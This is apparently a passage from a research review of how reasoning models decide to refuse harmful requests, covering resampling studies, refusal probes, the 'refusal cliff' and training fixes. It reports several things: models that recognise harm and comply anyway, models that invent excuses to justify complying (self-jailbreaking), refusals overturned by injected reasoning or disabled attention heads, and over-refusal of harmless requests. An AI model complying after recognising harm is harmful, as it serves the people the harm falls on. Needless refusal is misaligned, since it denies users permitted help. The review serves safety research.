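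On MaliciousInstruct, though, the smaller model's harmful compliance rose from 2% to 6%. If harmful requests and harmless lookalikes were equally common, the 32-point drop in over-refusal would outweigh this 4-point rise unless harmful compliance was more than eight times as bad as over-refusal. If it was 99 times as bad, as in the earlier phone example, the lookalikes would have to be about 12 times as common as the harmful requests for the drop to make up for the rise.

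Kim and Kim also measured the entropy of the reply's first word, which is zero when the model is certain what to write and higher when several words are likely. On AdvBench, the average was 0.04 for the model trained with both statement and rationale, and 1.11 for the model trained on rationales alone. They then removed words from the harmless XSTest-Safe prompts to see which most affected this entropy. For the model trained on rationales alone, the most influential words were relevant to the request's meaning in 78 of 79 prompts. For the model trained with the statement, they were relevant in 7, and in 48 they only sounded risky.

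These results suggest that training a model to open with a verdict encourages it to judge requests by superficial cues. The position matters, since moving the verdict to the end recovered about two-thirds of the gap in Llama. In Mistral-7B, the same change recovered only about 42% of the gap on one test and 23% on the other.

A fixed opening may reduce compliance with harmless requests as much as a refusal does, even if it contains no verdict. "Thank you for asking!" left Llama's compliance almost as low as the refusal statement did. If only the safety examples began with that phrase, the model could have learned to treat it as a refusal, because an explanation of what was wrong with the request always followed. Using fifteen wordings of the refusal statement instead of one raised compliance to 55% on both sets of harmless requests, which was still lower than with rationales alone.

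The experiment is small, and ordinary commercial training can do better. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 85% and 82% of the harmless requests, although it complied with 7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Kim and Kim's results are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of training response than for deciding how to train a finished model.

They also tried prompting the fine-tuned models to reason first. This barely helped the Llama model trained on a refusal statement followed by a rationale. Its compliance with harmless requests rose from 39% to 41% on XSTest-Safe and from 41% to 44% on OKTest. A model that has learned to open with a verdict may need further training, not just an instruction, before reasoning first makes much difference.

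## DeepSeek distillations and GPT-OSS, and where each settles on refusal

A chat model has usually settled on refusing by its first word. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied when four open reasoning models settle. DeepSeek made two of them by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 800,000 outputs of its much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained R1 with a reward for safe answers but documents no safety training for the two small models, so they probably learned to refuse by imitation. The third, Qwen3-8B, is also a distilled model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it examples to copy, and was explicitly taught how to reason about safety.

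### How much depends on the chain

The study began with 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts from five public collections. For the comparison of variances, Yamaguchi and colleagues added 500 borderline prompts, because some models, GPT-OSS-20B above all, refused so much of the original set. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain, which gave up to 25 answers per prompt. An automatic grader scored each answer without seeing the chain:

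score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness)/2.

Here refusal is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise, and the other two are ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. A reply that helps vaguely (0.25) but sounds authoritative (0.75) scores 0.5. GPT-OSS-20B graded all the answers, including its own, since it was also one of the four models tested. On a sample of 200 answers, its scores were close to those of GPT-4o mini, the model normally used for this grading.

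The spread of scores for a prompt is compared with the spread within each of its chains. In the earlier example of two chains, one always leading to refusal and the other always to help, the standard deviation was 0.5 for the prompt and 0 for each chain. With five chains, again each with a fixed outcome, the prompt's standard deviation is 0.49 if two lead to help and three to refusal, and 0.40 if the split is one to four.

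| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation per prompt | Standard deviation per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain of thought cut the average standard deviation by about half in the DeepSeek models, by 38% in Qwen3-8B and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. Once GPT-OSS-20B has finished its chain, its answer is almost certain. The DeepSeek models can still either refuse or comply when they move from the chain to the answer, and poorly aligned models sometimes abandon a refusal at that point. But some of the DeepSeek models' remaining variation probably comes from how specific or convincing their help was.

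Part of the reduction would appear even if the chain had no effect, because the standard deviation of five scores tends to be lower than that of 25. If every answer had a 10% chance of complying regardless of the chain, the standard deviation would average about 0.28 across 25 answers and 0.17 across five, which is also a fall of 38%. The average for Qwen3-8B is therefore weak evidence, and individual prompts are better evidence. If answers were coin flips unaffected by the chain, all five answers would agree within all five chains for about one prompt in a million. Yamaguchi and colleagues found dozens of prompts close to that pattern.

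GPT-OSS-20B's per-prompt standard deviation averaged 0.045, so at most about 10% of prompts can have reached 0.43, the level the researchers used to pick out prompts with divided outcomes. For the DeepSeek Llama model, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 49%.

### From the first sentence to the last

Yamaguchi and colleagues then resampled the chains sentence by sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each model, they drew 32 prompts at random from those with a standard deviation of at least 0.43 per prompt and at most 0.03 per chain. On these prompts, the model sometimes refuses and sometimes helps, and the chain determines which. Because the prompts were chosen for this reason, the results show where the decision falls when the chain matters, but not how often a model decides during its chain.

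In the DeepSeek model, the variation dropped sharply near the start and stayed low. For many prompts it seemed to vanish after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B it declined gradually over the whole chain of thought.

To test the effect of the first sentence, the researchers took openings that one DeepSeek model had written, put them back after the same request and generated 15 continuations of each. One request asked for insulting comments to post under a classmate's photos and updates. When the opening described a user asking for the insults, the model always refused. When it treated the comments as the model's own task, the average score was 0.99. The other DeepSeek model, which had written neither opening, scored 0.00 after the first and 0.93 after the second. Both models learned from R1, so they may have picked up the same association between certain openings and refusal.

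The published examples cover six requests. Nine of the openings describe someone making a request, and none of those averaged above 0.07 in the first model or 0.15 in the second. Openings that began the task without mentioning a user ranged from 0.18 to 0.99 in the first model, so this difference in framing explains only part of the pattern.

This is a poor way to decide. The model samples its opening sentence at random, and that sentence adds no information about the request, so two people who send identical words can get opposite answers. The sampled sentence acts much like an early push in the self-reinforcing version of the drift-diffusion model. It may not fully determine the outcome, since 15 refusals in a row are still consistent with the model complying up to 18% of the time.

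GPT-OSS-20B takes longer to settle on refusal than the DeepSeek distillations. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model copies the form of deliberation without its full function, whereas reinforcement learning lets a model discover reasoning that earns reward. They also note that the models differ in size.

The prompts differ too. The published DeepSeek examples include requests for help with identity theft and fake news meant to cause panic. Those for GPT-OSS-20B include a persuasive post against surrogacy and a question about which phrases might unintentionally distress someone at risk of self-harm. If GPT-OSS-20B refuses flagrant requests every time, the requests it refuses only sometimes will be harder to judge, and any model might take longer to decide on them. The plots also show position as a fraction of the chain, so a chain of six sentences that settles after two looks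 slower than one of 60 that settles after five. The gradual decline is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-OSS-20B's training keeps it from always deciding at the start, though it is good evidence that the model doesn't always do so.

### Prompts on which the chain may not matter

The results look different on a wider set of prompts. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B and three other reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts and up to 6,750 harmless ones, without selecting for divided outcomes. A linear probe on the first token of the reasoning chain predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. They also trained probes at points throughout the prompt. The signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply at the end, much as in chat models.

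Their check for superficial cues was a classifier given only the first word of the reasoning chain. It did little better than guessing in most models, so the first word alone doesn't reveal the outcome in those models. The check doesn't show that the probe beats a classifier given the request, which is the harder test for a refusal probe.

Ri and colleagues also cut chains at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and generated eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. Coin flips would average 0.875 on this measure, and all four models were below 0.2 by the first cut. An average of 0.2 could mean that every chain still has about a 6% chance of the rarer outcome, or that 23% of chains are equally likely to end in either outcome and the rest are settled. In the second case, the unsettled chains could easily include those from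 the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected. The two studies are therefore compatible. On most prompts GPT-OSS-20B settles early or never wavers, and on a minority it takes longer.

The text can look undecided after the outcome is almost settled. Ri and colleagues had three language models label each sentence in a sample of chains as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. They then generated 100 answers before and after each change of stance. About 74% of the changes came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. A chain about the locked phone might include "but the owner could have consented" when this is unlikely to change the answer.

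Ri and colleagues compared each model's majority verdict over 32 answers with thinking and 32 without. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same verdict. Among the rest, thinking made three of the models comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In drift-diffusion terms, thinking seems to have moved the starting point rather than increased the drift.

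### The sentence after the restatement

*SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common structure in reasoning chains like DeepSeek's. The model first restates the request in its own words, then begins to work out a response in the next sentence, which the paper calls the key sentence. The answer will probably be safe if the model expresses concern there ("Hmm, this is concerning") and will probably be harmful if it starts on the task.

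They annotated 30 responses to harmful requests from the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation and 30 from a version with extra safety training. Every response began with a restatement. A key sentence indicating the outcome followed in 26 of the original model's responses (86.7%) and in all 30 from the safety-trained version. In some of the four exceptions, the original model raised safety at the beginning but still answered the harmful request.

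This supports the idea that the model decides early, but places the sign of that decision slightly later than Yamaguchi and colleagues do. The two accounts are compatible if the wording of the restatement influences whether the model refuses and the key sentence shows the result. For the phone request, "someone wants to get into a phone" might make "this could be a privacy problem" more likely as the next thought, while "I need to get into a phone" might make "first, I should check the model number" more likely. But annotating finished responses shows only that the key sentence and the answer are correlated. Separating the key sentence's effect from the restatement's would require resampling before and after the key sentence.

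When the safety-trained model helped with a disguised harmful request, its restatement of the request often contained enough to recognise the harm. Zhou and colleagues collected 148 restatements from such cases. Given only the restatement, the same model judged the request unsafe 80.4% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 59.9% of the time. All the requests were harmful, so a judge that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

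Zhou and colleagues then trained the model to represent the safety of the request more clearly before the key sentence, and to rely more on its restatement of the request when writing that sentence. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rate of harmful answers was 16.3%, compared with 23.2% after ordinary safety training. Some of this improvement came from extra caution, since the model answered only 78.2% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 82.6% after ordinary safety training and 96.8% for the original distillation.

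### Correcting the first few steps

If the early part of the chain of thought determines the answer, correcting it should change the answer. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested this on six reasoning models that accept images as well as text. A separate safety model scores each reasoning step. If the score falls below a threshold, the software rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the reasoning model rewrite it.

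Reasoning training had made some of these models much less safe. On one set of attacks, R1-Onevision gave harmful output 69.07% of the time, versus 19.13% for its base model. The correction reduced R1-Onevision's rate to 5.65%. Across five of the models, average attack success fell from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on mathematical questions about images stayed at 63.5%. Those questions are very different from borderline requests, so the accuracy figure is weak evidence about over-refusal.

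Ghosal and colleagues then allowed corrections only in the first few steps. In three pairings of a model with a set of attacks, most of the benefit came within the first one to three steps, and later corrections added little. This fits the early-decision reading, but it doesn't show that a late correction would fail, because the experiment varied how many early steps could be corrected, not when correction began.

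In three models, generating up to 20 candidates for the next step and keeping the safest did not raise the score above the threshold. With the inserted phrase, two candidates were enough. Resampling would probably have shown these models as committed to a harmful answer, yet adding three words redirected them. A model that is committed to an answer when left alone may therefore still respond to new text.

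The wording also mattered. "Wait, think again" left the safety score below the threshold, while phrases that mentioned safety raised it above. More reasoning helped only when something directed it to the right question. For example, if a model has begun explaining how to unlock a phone, a reminder to check whose phone it is may help more than another thousand words of reasoning.

### A written policy to reason from

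Deliberative alignment is meant to make the model supply that reminder itself. It teaches the model the text of the safety rules, whereas ordinary safety training shows it examples of good and bad answers and leaves it to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the method for its o-series reasoning models, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists it as part of the training of both GPT-OSS models.

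The training starts with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful but has had no safety training. Developers give it a request and the relevant part of a written safety policy, and it produces a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. For the locked phone, the policy might say to help owners recover access and to refuse help with getting into someone else's device. A second model, given the policy, filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the policy from the remaining examples and train the model on the request, chain and answer, so it has to learn to recall the policy. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that the second model judges to follow the policy.

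In OpenAI's published example, a user encodes a request for payment methods that the police can't trace and tells the model not to reveal the decoded message. The o1 model decodes it, recognises the attempt to trick it, recalls the rule against facilitating wrongdoing and refuses. This is the best kind of case for deciding late, because a model that decided at the first word would have to judge the request before decoding it.

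OpenAI reports that o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. This need not contradict the finding of Ri and colleagues that thinking reduced only one type of error at a time, because they compared each model with itself, while OpenAI compared o1 with models that differed from it in much besides deliberation. Training like o1's might also improve the decisions a model makes without deliberating. After applying a policy thousands of times in training, a model may recognise a violation before it writes anything, and turning off its thinking would then make its decisions only slightly worse.

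Yamaguchi and colleagues print a GPT-OSS-20B chain that fits this possibility. The model calls a flagrant drug request "disallowed" in the chain's second sentence and only afterwards supports that verdict by naming the policy category that forbids the request. The policy may still have shaped the verdict through training.

Smaller models that copy this kind of reasoning seem to learn it only partly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models on policy-based reasoning chains from stronger reasoning models and sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many requests that the small model answered unsafely in a single try, more than half of the eight answers were safe. The unsafe answers resembled those the model would have given before this training. Selecting the answer whose activations differed most from the original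 model's reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but also reduced general ability somewhat.

Keeping the model's most confident answer instead raised attack success by 46% to 87%. A stopping rule based on that kind of confidence would tend to stop these models on the wrong answers.

### Arguing GPT-OSS into and out of a refusal

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested whether GPT-OSS-20B can change its verdict in response to reasoning, which is a separate question from when it normally settles. The test supplied part of the model's reasoning and let the model finish. The model refused all seven benign requests when the supplied reasoning presented them as harmful. When the reasoning presented violating requests as innocent, the model complied with six of ten that it normally refused, and with five of ten in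 a repeat of the test.

These samples are very small, so the 95% intervals are wide, from 65% to 100% for the first result and from 31% to 83% for the second. We also can't conclude that GPT-OSS-20B is easier to argue into refusing than out of it, because the violating requests were ones it consistently refused, while Reblitz-Richardson describes the benign ones as "unsaturated", meaning that the model's response to them still had room to change.

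The evidence for reversibility comes only from the model's answers. As the supplied argument became stronger, the model's activations also moved along the refusal direction towards compliance. But when Reblitz-Richardson checked 500 random directions with a similar spread of activations, the activations moved at least as far along about one in five of them. The supplied text changes the activations in many ways at once, so movement along the refusal direction isn't evidence that this direction was responsible for the change in the answers.

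The same paper describes Llama-3.1-8B as committing "early", meaning that the decision forms in an early layer while the model processes a single token just before its reply. The word doesn't refer to position in a chain of thought, which this chat model doesn't write. It is easy to confuse this with the unrelated finding that DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter distillation, built from Llama-3.1-8B, tends to settle early in the text.

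The supplied reasoning also differs from the text in the resampling experiments, where models continued what they had written themselves. GPT-OSS-20B might rarely produce arguments like the supplied ones on its own. The test shows that reasoning can change the model's verdict, but not how often its own reasoning reverses a first impression.

A study of the larger GPT-OSS-120B offers an account of how the two might interact. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* identifies a signal of harmfulness that is present before the model deliberates, and a separate signal that tracks whether the chain of thought is coherent with the request. The second appears to control how far the model trusts its own reasoning, and so whether that reasoning can override the first impression. A rough way to write this is

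L = h + w·r,

where L is the final leaning towards refusal, h is the initial harm signal, r is the leaning of the reasoning and w is how much the model trusts it. The formula is a simplification, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose the executor's request about a dead parent's phone gives h = 1, because the phone belongs to someone else, and the reasoning about inheritance gives r = −3. With w = 0.5, L is −0.5 and the model helps. With w = 0.2, L is 0.4 and it refuses after writing out a good case for helping.

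This could explain how the same model's decision can look settled at the first token and still respond to argument. A probe at the start would measure h, which predicts the outcome whenever the reasoning agrees with it or carries little weight. The study also found that the refusal direction was the best at separating refusals from compliance but poor at controlling the outcome. Intervening strongly on it left the model deliberating endlessly.

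### The value of a revisable refusal

Reblitz-Richardson sees arguments for and against letting reasoning change whether a model refuses. It makes the refusal easier to audit, since the considerations behind it are in the text, but an attacker who can write into that text can argue the model out of refusing.

Even without an attacker, revision helps only if it is selective. Suppose a model's first impression is wrong for 10% of requests and its reasoning reverses 60% of those mistakes. If it also reverses 5% of the correct verdicts, the error rate falls only from 10% to 8.5%, because correct verdicts outnumber mistakes nine to one. If it reverses 7% of the correct verdicts, the error rate rises to 10.3%. Ri and colleagues found that thinking reduced one type of error and increased the other, as one would expect from reasoning that isn't selective enough.

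Reconsidering can lead a model to help the owner who forgot their passcode after first refusing, or to withdraw its help from someone trying to read their partner's messages. If harmful compliance is much worse than needless refusal, a model should need a stronger argument to abandon a refusal than to abandon an answer. The experiments on GPT-OSS-20B are too small to show whether that model does.

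The risk from this vulnerability depends on who can write into the model's reasoning. On a hosted service, the developer can prevent users from editing the reasoning, but they can still put a misleading argument in the request. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write its reasoning directly. A determined attacker could also retrain such a model to stop refusing, as OpenAI acknowledges in the model card, so making its refusals impossible to argue with would block only one method of attack.

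Some developers may prefer that the model decide whether to refuse before it starts its chain of thought. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a way to train this. A classifier learns the refusal decisions of a safer model, and its predictions serve as training targets for the reasoning model's internal state. The reasoning model learns to refuse harmful requests without a chain of thought and to reason as usual about benign ones. An immediate refusal leaves no reasoning that an attacker could redirect or that the model could use to talk itself into complying. But if the model wrongly judges the executor's request to be harmful, it refuses without the reasoning about inheritance that might have corrected the mistake.

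## Models that recognise harm and then comply

Some reasoning models identify the harm in a request and then help anyway. Asked how to get into a phone, such a model might write that it belongs to a sleeping partner who hasn't given permission, and then explain how to unlock it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, by Yin, Leong and colleagues, examines the internals of models and locates this failure in the last few tokens before the answer.

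### The path of the refusal score

Yin and colleagues trained a logistic probe of the usual form:

P(refusal | hⱼ) = σ(W·hⱼ + b),

where hⱼ is the last layer's activations at token j. They call the result the refusal score. Each training example was a complete sequence of request, chain of thought and the tokens that close the chain, and the probe saw only the activations at the final token. The refusals came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and counted as refusals if a phrase such as "I'm sorry" appeared in the first 32 tokens of the answer. The other examples were harmless requests with ordinary answers. Yin and colleagues give the number of examples as 256, though their appendix lists 256 as the batch size, so the total may have been larger. The probe was right more than 95% of the time on held-out examples from the same sources.

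Yin and colleagues then applied it at every token, from the start of the request to the end of the reasoning. On harmful requests, the score rose gradually and levelled off. In poorly aligned models, it then fell abruptly over the final tokens of the reasoning, a drop they call the refusal cliff. Before the drop, these models scored about as high as well-aligned ones.

The study covered models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Skywork and Phi families. DeepSeek's Llama-8B and Qwen-7B distillations show the cliff. The Phi models and Qwen3's thinking models show little or no cliff, and their scores may rise at the end.

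The low score at the final token is unsurprising. There, the probe is doing what it was trained to do, distinguishing a model about to refuse from one about to help, and a model about to help should score low. The high plateau before it is surprising, and it occurs where the probe is furthest from its training data.

### Heads that suppress refusal

The closing tokens are nearly the same in every chain, so Yin and colleagues reasoned that something in the earlier text must cause the drop. Attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one, were the obvious suspects. For head h in layer i, they isolated what that head alone adds to the activations at the drop, Δhᵢ,ₕ, and passed it through the probe without the final σ:

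sᵢ,ₕ = W·Δhᵢ,ₕ + b.

Yin and colleagues found that a small share of attention heads strongly suppressed refusal, and they tested the effect of disabling these "refusal suppression heads". Disabling 3% of heads (about 31 of the 1,024 in the Llama distillation) brought the harmful compliance rate below 10%. The refusal score more than doubled when they disabled 10%.

This is good evidence that the heads influence refusal, but weaker evidence that they overturn an earlier decision to refuse, because the method switches a head off at every token, not only at the drop. The tests used only harmful requests, so the altered models might also have refused harmless ones more often. Yin and colleagues warn that the same heads may serve other tasks, that models can compensate for missing parts, and that removing many heads can make the output break down.

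Other work partly supports the explanation. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies attention heads that shift attention away from the chain of thought, which limits rationalisation and makes refusal possible. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports that no single head could restore an explicit refusal in any of the chat model families tested. This suggests that refusal seldom depends on one component, though a group of 31 heads could still restore it in a reasoning model.

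### Repair with 700 examples

If a model already recognises the harm, a little training might be enough to make it act on that. Yin and colleagues chose training examples by the size of the drop:

misalignment score = I − I′,

where I is the highest refusal score during the reasoning and I′ is the score at the end. A chain that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 scores 0.7 and goes into the training set before one that falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

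They selected 700 examples from a pool of 40,000, or 1.75%. The abstract correctly gives the share as 1.7%, but the introduction gives it as 1.3%, which would be 520 examples. The table shows the harmful compliance rate after each kind of training.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench, Llama-8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen-7B | WildJailbreak, Llama-8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
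| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 21,566 chosen by keywords | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| 5,616 chosen by a language model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the 700 examples produces most of the improvement, though harmful compliance remains two to six times as common as after training on the full set. General ability also falls less. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the two models' scores dropped by 1.0 and 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 after full training.

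The comparison doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples, so it can't show that selecting for the drop caused the result. Small sets often work without such selection. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) added 50 safety examples to a model's reasoning training and got refusal rates above 95% on safety benchmarks.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* also does not measure over-refusal, which can rise a great deal under this kind of training. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Llama distillation after training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples. Harmful compliance on one benchmark fell from 37.3% to 0.3%, but over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 25.2%. The repair in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* may have caused a similar increase in over-refusal.

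### Cutting the reasoning short

Yin and colleagues also cut the reasoning chains at different points, inserted the tokens that close the reasoning, and made the model answer. The earlier the cut, the smaller the drop in the refusal score and the more harmful requests the model refused. This could be read as a sign that these models think for too long and should stop sooner.

The results don't support that conclusion, mainly because they cover only harmful requests, and a model that refuses more of everything would look better on this test. Ri and colleagues made similar cuts on both harmful and harmless requests, and the results matched their comparison of thinking with no thinking. In three of the four models, shorter reasoning tended to mean more refusals of both, and GPT-OSS-20B again showed the reverse.

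Two of those three models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, come from families in which Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff. Clipping therefore raises refusals in models with and without a cliff, so this rise is weak evidence about what causes the cliff.

More thinking can help as well. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, tried several lengths of reasoning on DeepSeek's R1 models. An empty chain of thought gave the safest answers. But forcing the model to keep going, by replacing the marker that ends the reasoning up to ten times or until the chain reached 10,000 tokens, also made answers safer than the default length did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra text gives the model a chance to reflect on what it has written. If stopping earlier were simply better, the longest chains should have been the least safe. (Ri and colleagues found that forcing their models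 past the natural stopping point changed little.)

The clipping result is also evidence that the transition from reasoning to answer isn't the whole problem. Every clipped chain still ended with the same closing tokens. If those tokens alone caused the model to comply, cutting the chain earlier shouldn't have raised refusals. Something in the later reasoning must matter, whether because it contains arguments for helping or because the heads that suppress refusal draw on it.

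### Three explanations for a late drop

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the model reverses its initial judgement, stopping the reasoning once it has recognised the harm could prevent the error. If the model gathers the evidence but fails to use it when it answers, the developer should fix how the reasoning feeds into the answer rather than change its length. If the plateau is an artefact of the probe, there may be no refusal for either remedy to recover.

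#### A real change of mind

Models sometimes reason their way out of a refusal. Yong and Bach studied this in models trained to reason about mathematics or code. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, these models complied 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from. In roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the chain of thought contained a sentence that excused the request, often by inventing a benign purpose. For the phone request, that sentence might be "Maybe they share the phone." In more than 85% of the chains with such an excuse, the model had also recognised that the request was harmful or illegal.

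Yong and Bach traced one such chain sentence by sentence in the model s1.1-7B. After the excusing sentences, the activations moved towards compliance and away from perceiving harm. When they pushed the activations back towards perceiving harm just after an excusing sentence, refusals could return. The change in perceived harm therefore probably helped cause the compliance.

But these changes of mind happen at particular sentences, which fall at different places in different chains, so the refusal score averaged over many chains should decline gradually. Yin and colleagues instead found a plateau followed by a cliff at the closing tokens. Changes of mind therefore probably explain many harmful answers but not this sudden drop.

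#### Evidence that the model doesn't use

On this account, the model recognises the harm throughout, but this has too little effect on its answer. In Wald's terms, the running total has passed the upper bound and the inspector accepts the batch anyway, so collecting more or less evidence wouldn't help.

Models fairly often recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. When asked directly, the models in Yong and Bach's study classified 95% to 99% of the harmful requests as unsafe, though this test included no harmless ones. A small prompt can be enough to make such a model refuse. When Yang and colleagues made the two DeepSeek distillations begin their reasoning with the word "Safety", harmful compliance fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen model. In chat models, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) traces a loss of refusals to the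 answer format and finds the same internal pattern across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions.

Responses that combine a safe chain with an unsafe answer are rare, however, and they should be common if the fault lies only in the step from reasoning to answer. Jiang and colleagues used a safety classifier to judge the chain and the answer separately in responses from the R1 models.

| | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
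|---|---|---|
| Safe chain, safe answer | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Safe chain, unsafe answer | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe chain, safe answer | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Unsafe chain, unsafe answer | 34.8% | 36.5% |

Only about one in 20 unsafe answers on StrongReject followed a safe reasoning chain, compared with about one in seven on WildJailbreak. On StrongReject, an unsafe chain followed by a safe answer was 13 times as common as the reverse. The classifier judges content, so it counts a chain as unsafe if the chain calls a request wrong and then works out how to fulfil it. In such cases the model still fails to act on harm it has recognised, but the failure is visible in the reasoning rather than occurring in the last few tokens.

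#### An artefact of the probe

The training data for Yin's probe contained no harmful requests that the model complied with, so the probe could be detecting harm, refusal or both. The same ambiguity applies to the direction that Arditi and colleagues found in chat models.

Suppose the probe responds to a harmful subject in the middle of the chain and to the upcoming words of the answer at the end. On harmful requests, a well-aligned model would then score high throughout, while a poorly aligned one would score high and then low. Harmless requests would score low throughout. Yin and colleagues report these patterns, which would appear even if the poorly aligned model never intended to refuse.

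The probe's position can't be the only cause of the cliff. If the middle of a chain raised the score regardless of content, harmless requests would show a cliff too, since their chains end with the same closing tokens. Yin and colleagues report that they don't. Any artefact must therefore involve the request's content, such as its subject or vocabulary.

Measures that don't rely on this probe give different curves. Ri and colleagues grouped chains by whether they ended in refusal or compliance, and at each position compared the distance between the two groups' average activations with the spread within each group. They calculated this separately at each position, so the result doesn't depend on a probe generalising beyond its training data. The separation was high at the first token, low through the middle and high again at the end, including in DeepSeek's Llama distillation. The two groups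 were therefore hardest to tell apart where Yin's plateau lies. Part of the dip may come from the text itself, since chains begin and end in similar ways but vary a lot in between, which increases the spread within each group.

Yang and colleagues measured activations along refusal directions taken from ordinary chat models. In both of the DeepSeek distillations that have a cliff at the end of the chain in Yin's study, this signal fell at the first generated token. But Yang and colleagues had located the relevant attention heads by contrasting the opening words "Sure" and "I", and the distillations nearly always open with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. The Llama distillation's signal also fell on harmless requests. Much of this early drop may therefore reflect the model's habitual opening. When these models lose their refusal signal evidently depends on how it is measured.

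The plateau in Yin's study most likely shows that the model recognises something harmful in the request. The probe's training data doesn't support interpreting the plateau as an intention to refuse.

### An experiment to tell them apart

A test that could distinguish between the explanations would give a model with a cliff, such as the Llama distillation, both harmful requests and harmless ones that contain alarming words. It would combine three measurements on the same reasoning chains: the refusal score at the plateau, the answers the model gives when forced to stop reasoning there, and the effect of switching off the suppression heads only at the closing tokens, with the text of the chain unchanged.

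| Explanation | Plateau score on harmless requests with alarming words | Answers forced from the plateau on harmful requests | Heads switched off at the closing tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of mind | Low | Mostly refusals | Few new refusals |
| Evidence not used | Low | Mostly help | Many new refusals, nearly all of harmful requests |
| Artefact of the probe | High | Unrelated to the score | Unrelated to the score |

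Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning is the best way to test whether its decision changed or it failed to use the evidence of harm in its answer. A model whose decision is still to refuse halfway through should refuse if forced to answer there. If the fault is in the step from reasoning to answer, the model should comply wherever the reasoning is cut, because each cut is followed by the same tokens that normally end the reasoning. The clipping results somewhat favour a changed decision, but they need to be compared with results on harmless requests.

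The last column is harder to interpret because a strong enough push towards refusal makes a model refuse anything. Gemma, for example, refused to answer a question about yoga. New refusals therefore count as recovered evidence only if the model keeps answering the harmless requests.

The researcher should also train a new probe at the plateau, using only harmful requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, so that the topic no longer predicts the label. If that probe can't predict the forced answers, the high score in the middle of the chain reflects the request rather than the model's decision.

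*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that interfering with the activations behind refusal in the Llama distillation overturned 39% of refusals when the model kept its original chain of thought, and 70% when the chain was removed. The written reasoning helped maintain those refusals, so this model doesn't simply ignore its reasoning when it answers. Given a request about a partner's phone, it may well refuse after a chain that ends in a clear "I should decline", but comply after one where it recognises the problem without concluding that it should decline.

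## Probes that forecast a harmful answer before reasoning ends

A model can recognise harm in its chain of thought and still help, so the text of the chain is an unreliable guide to the answer. The model's activations might predict the answer better. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested this on two DeepSeek distillations and on s1.1, a family of Qwen models fine-tuned on 1,000 science and mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. These models comply with most harmful requests.

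### Training on unfinished chains

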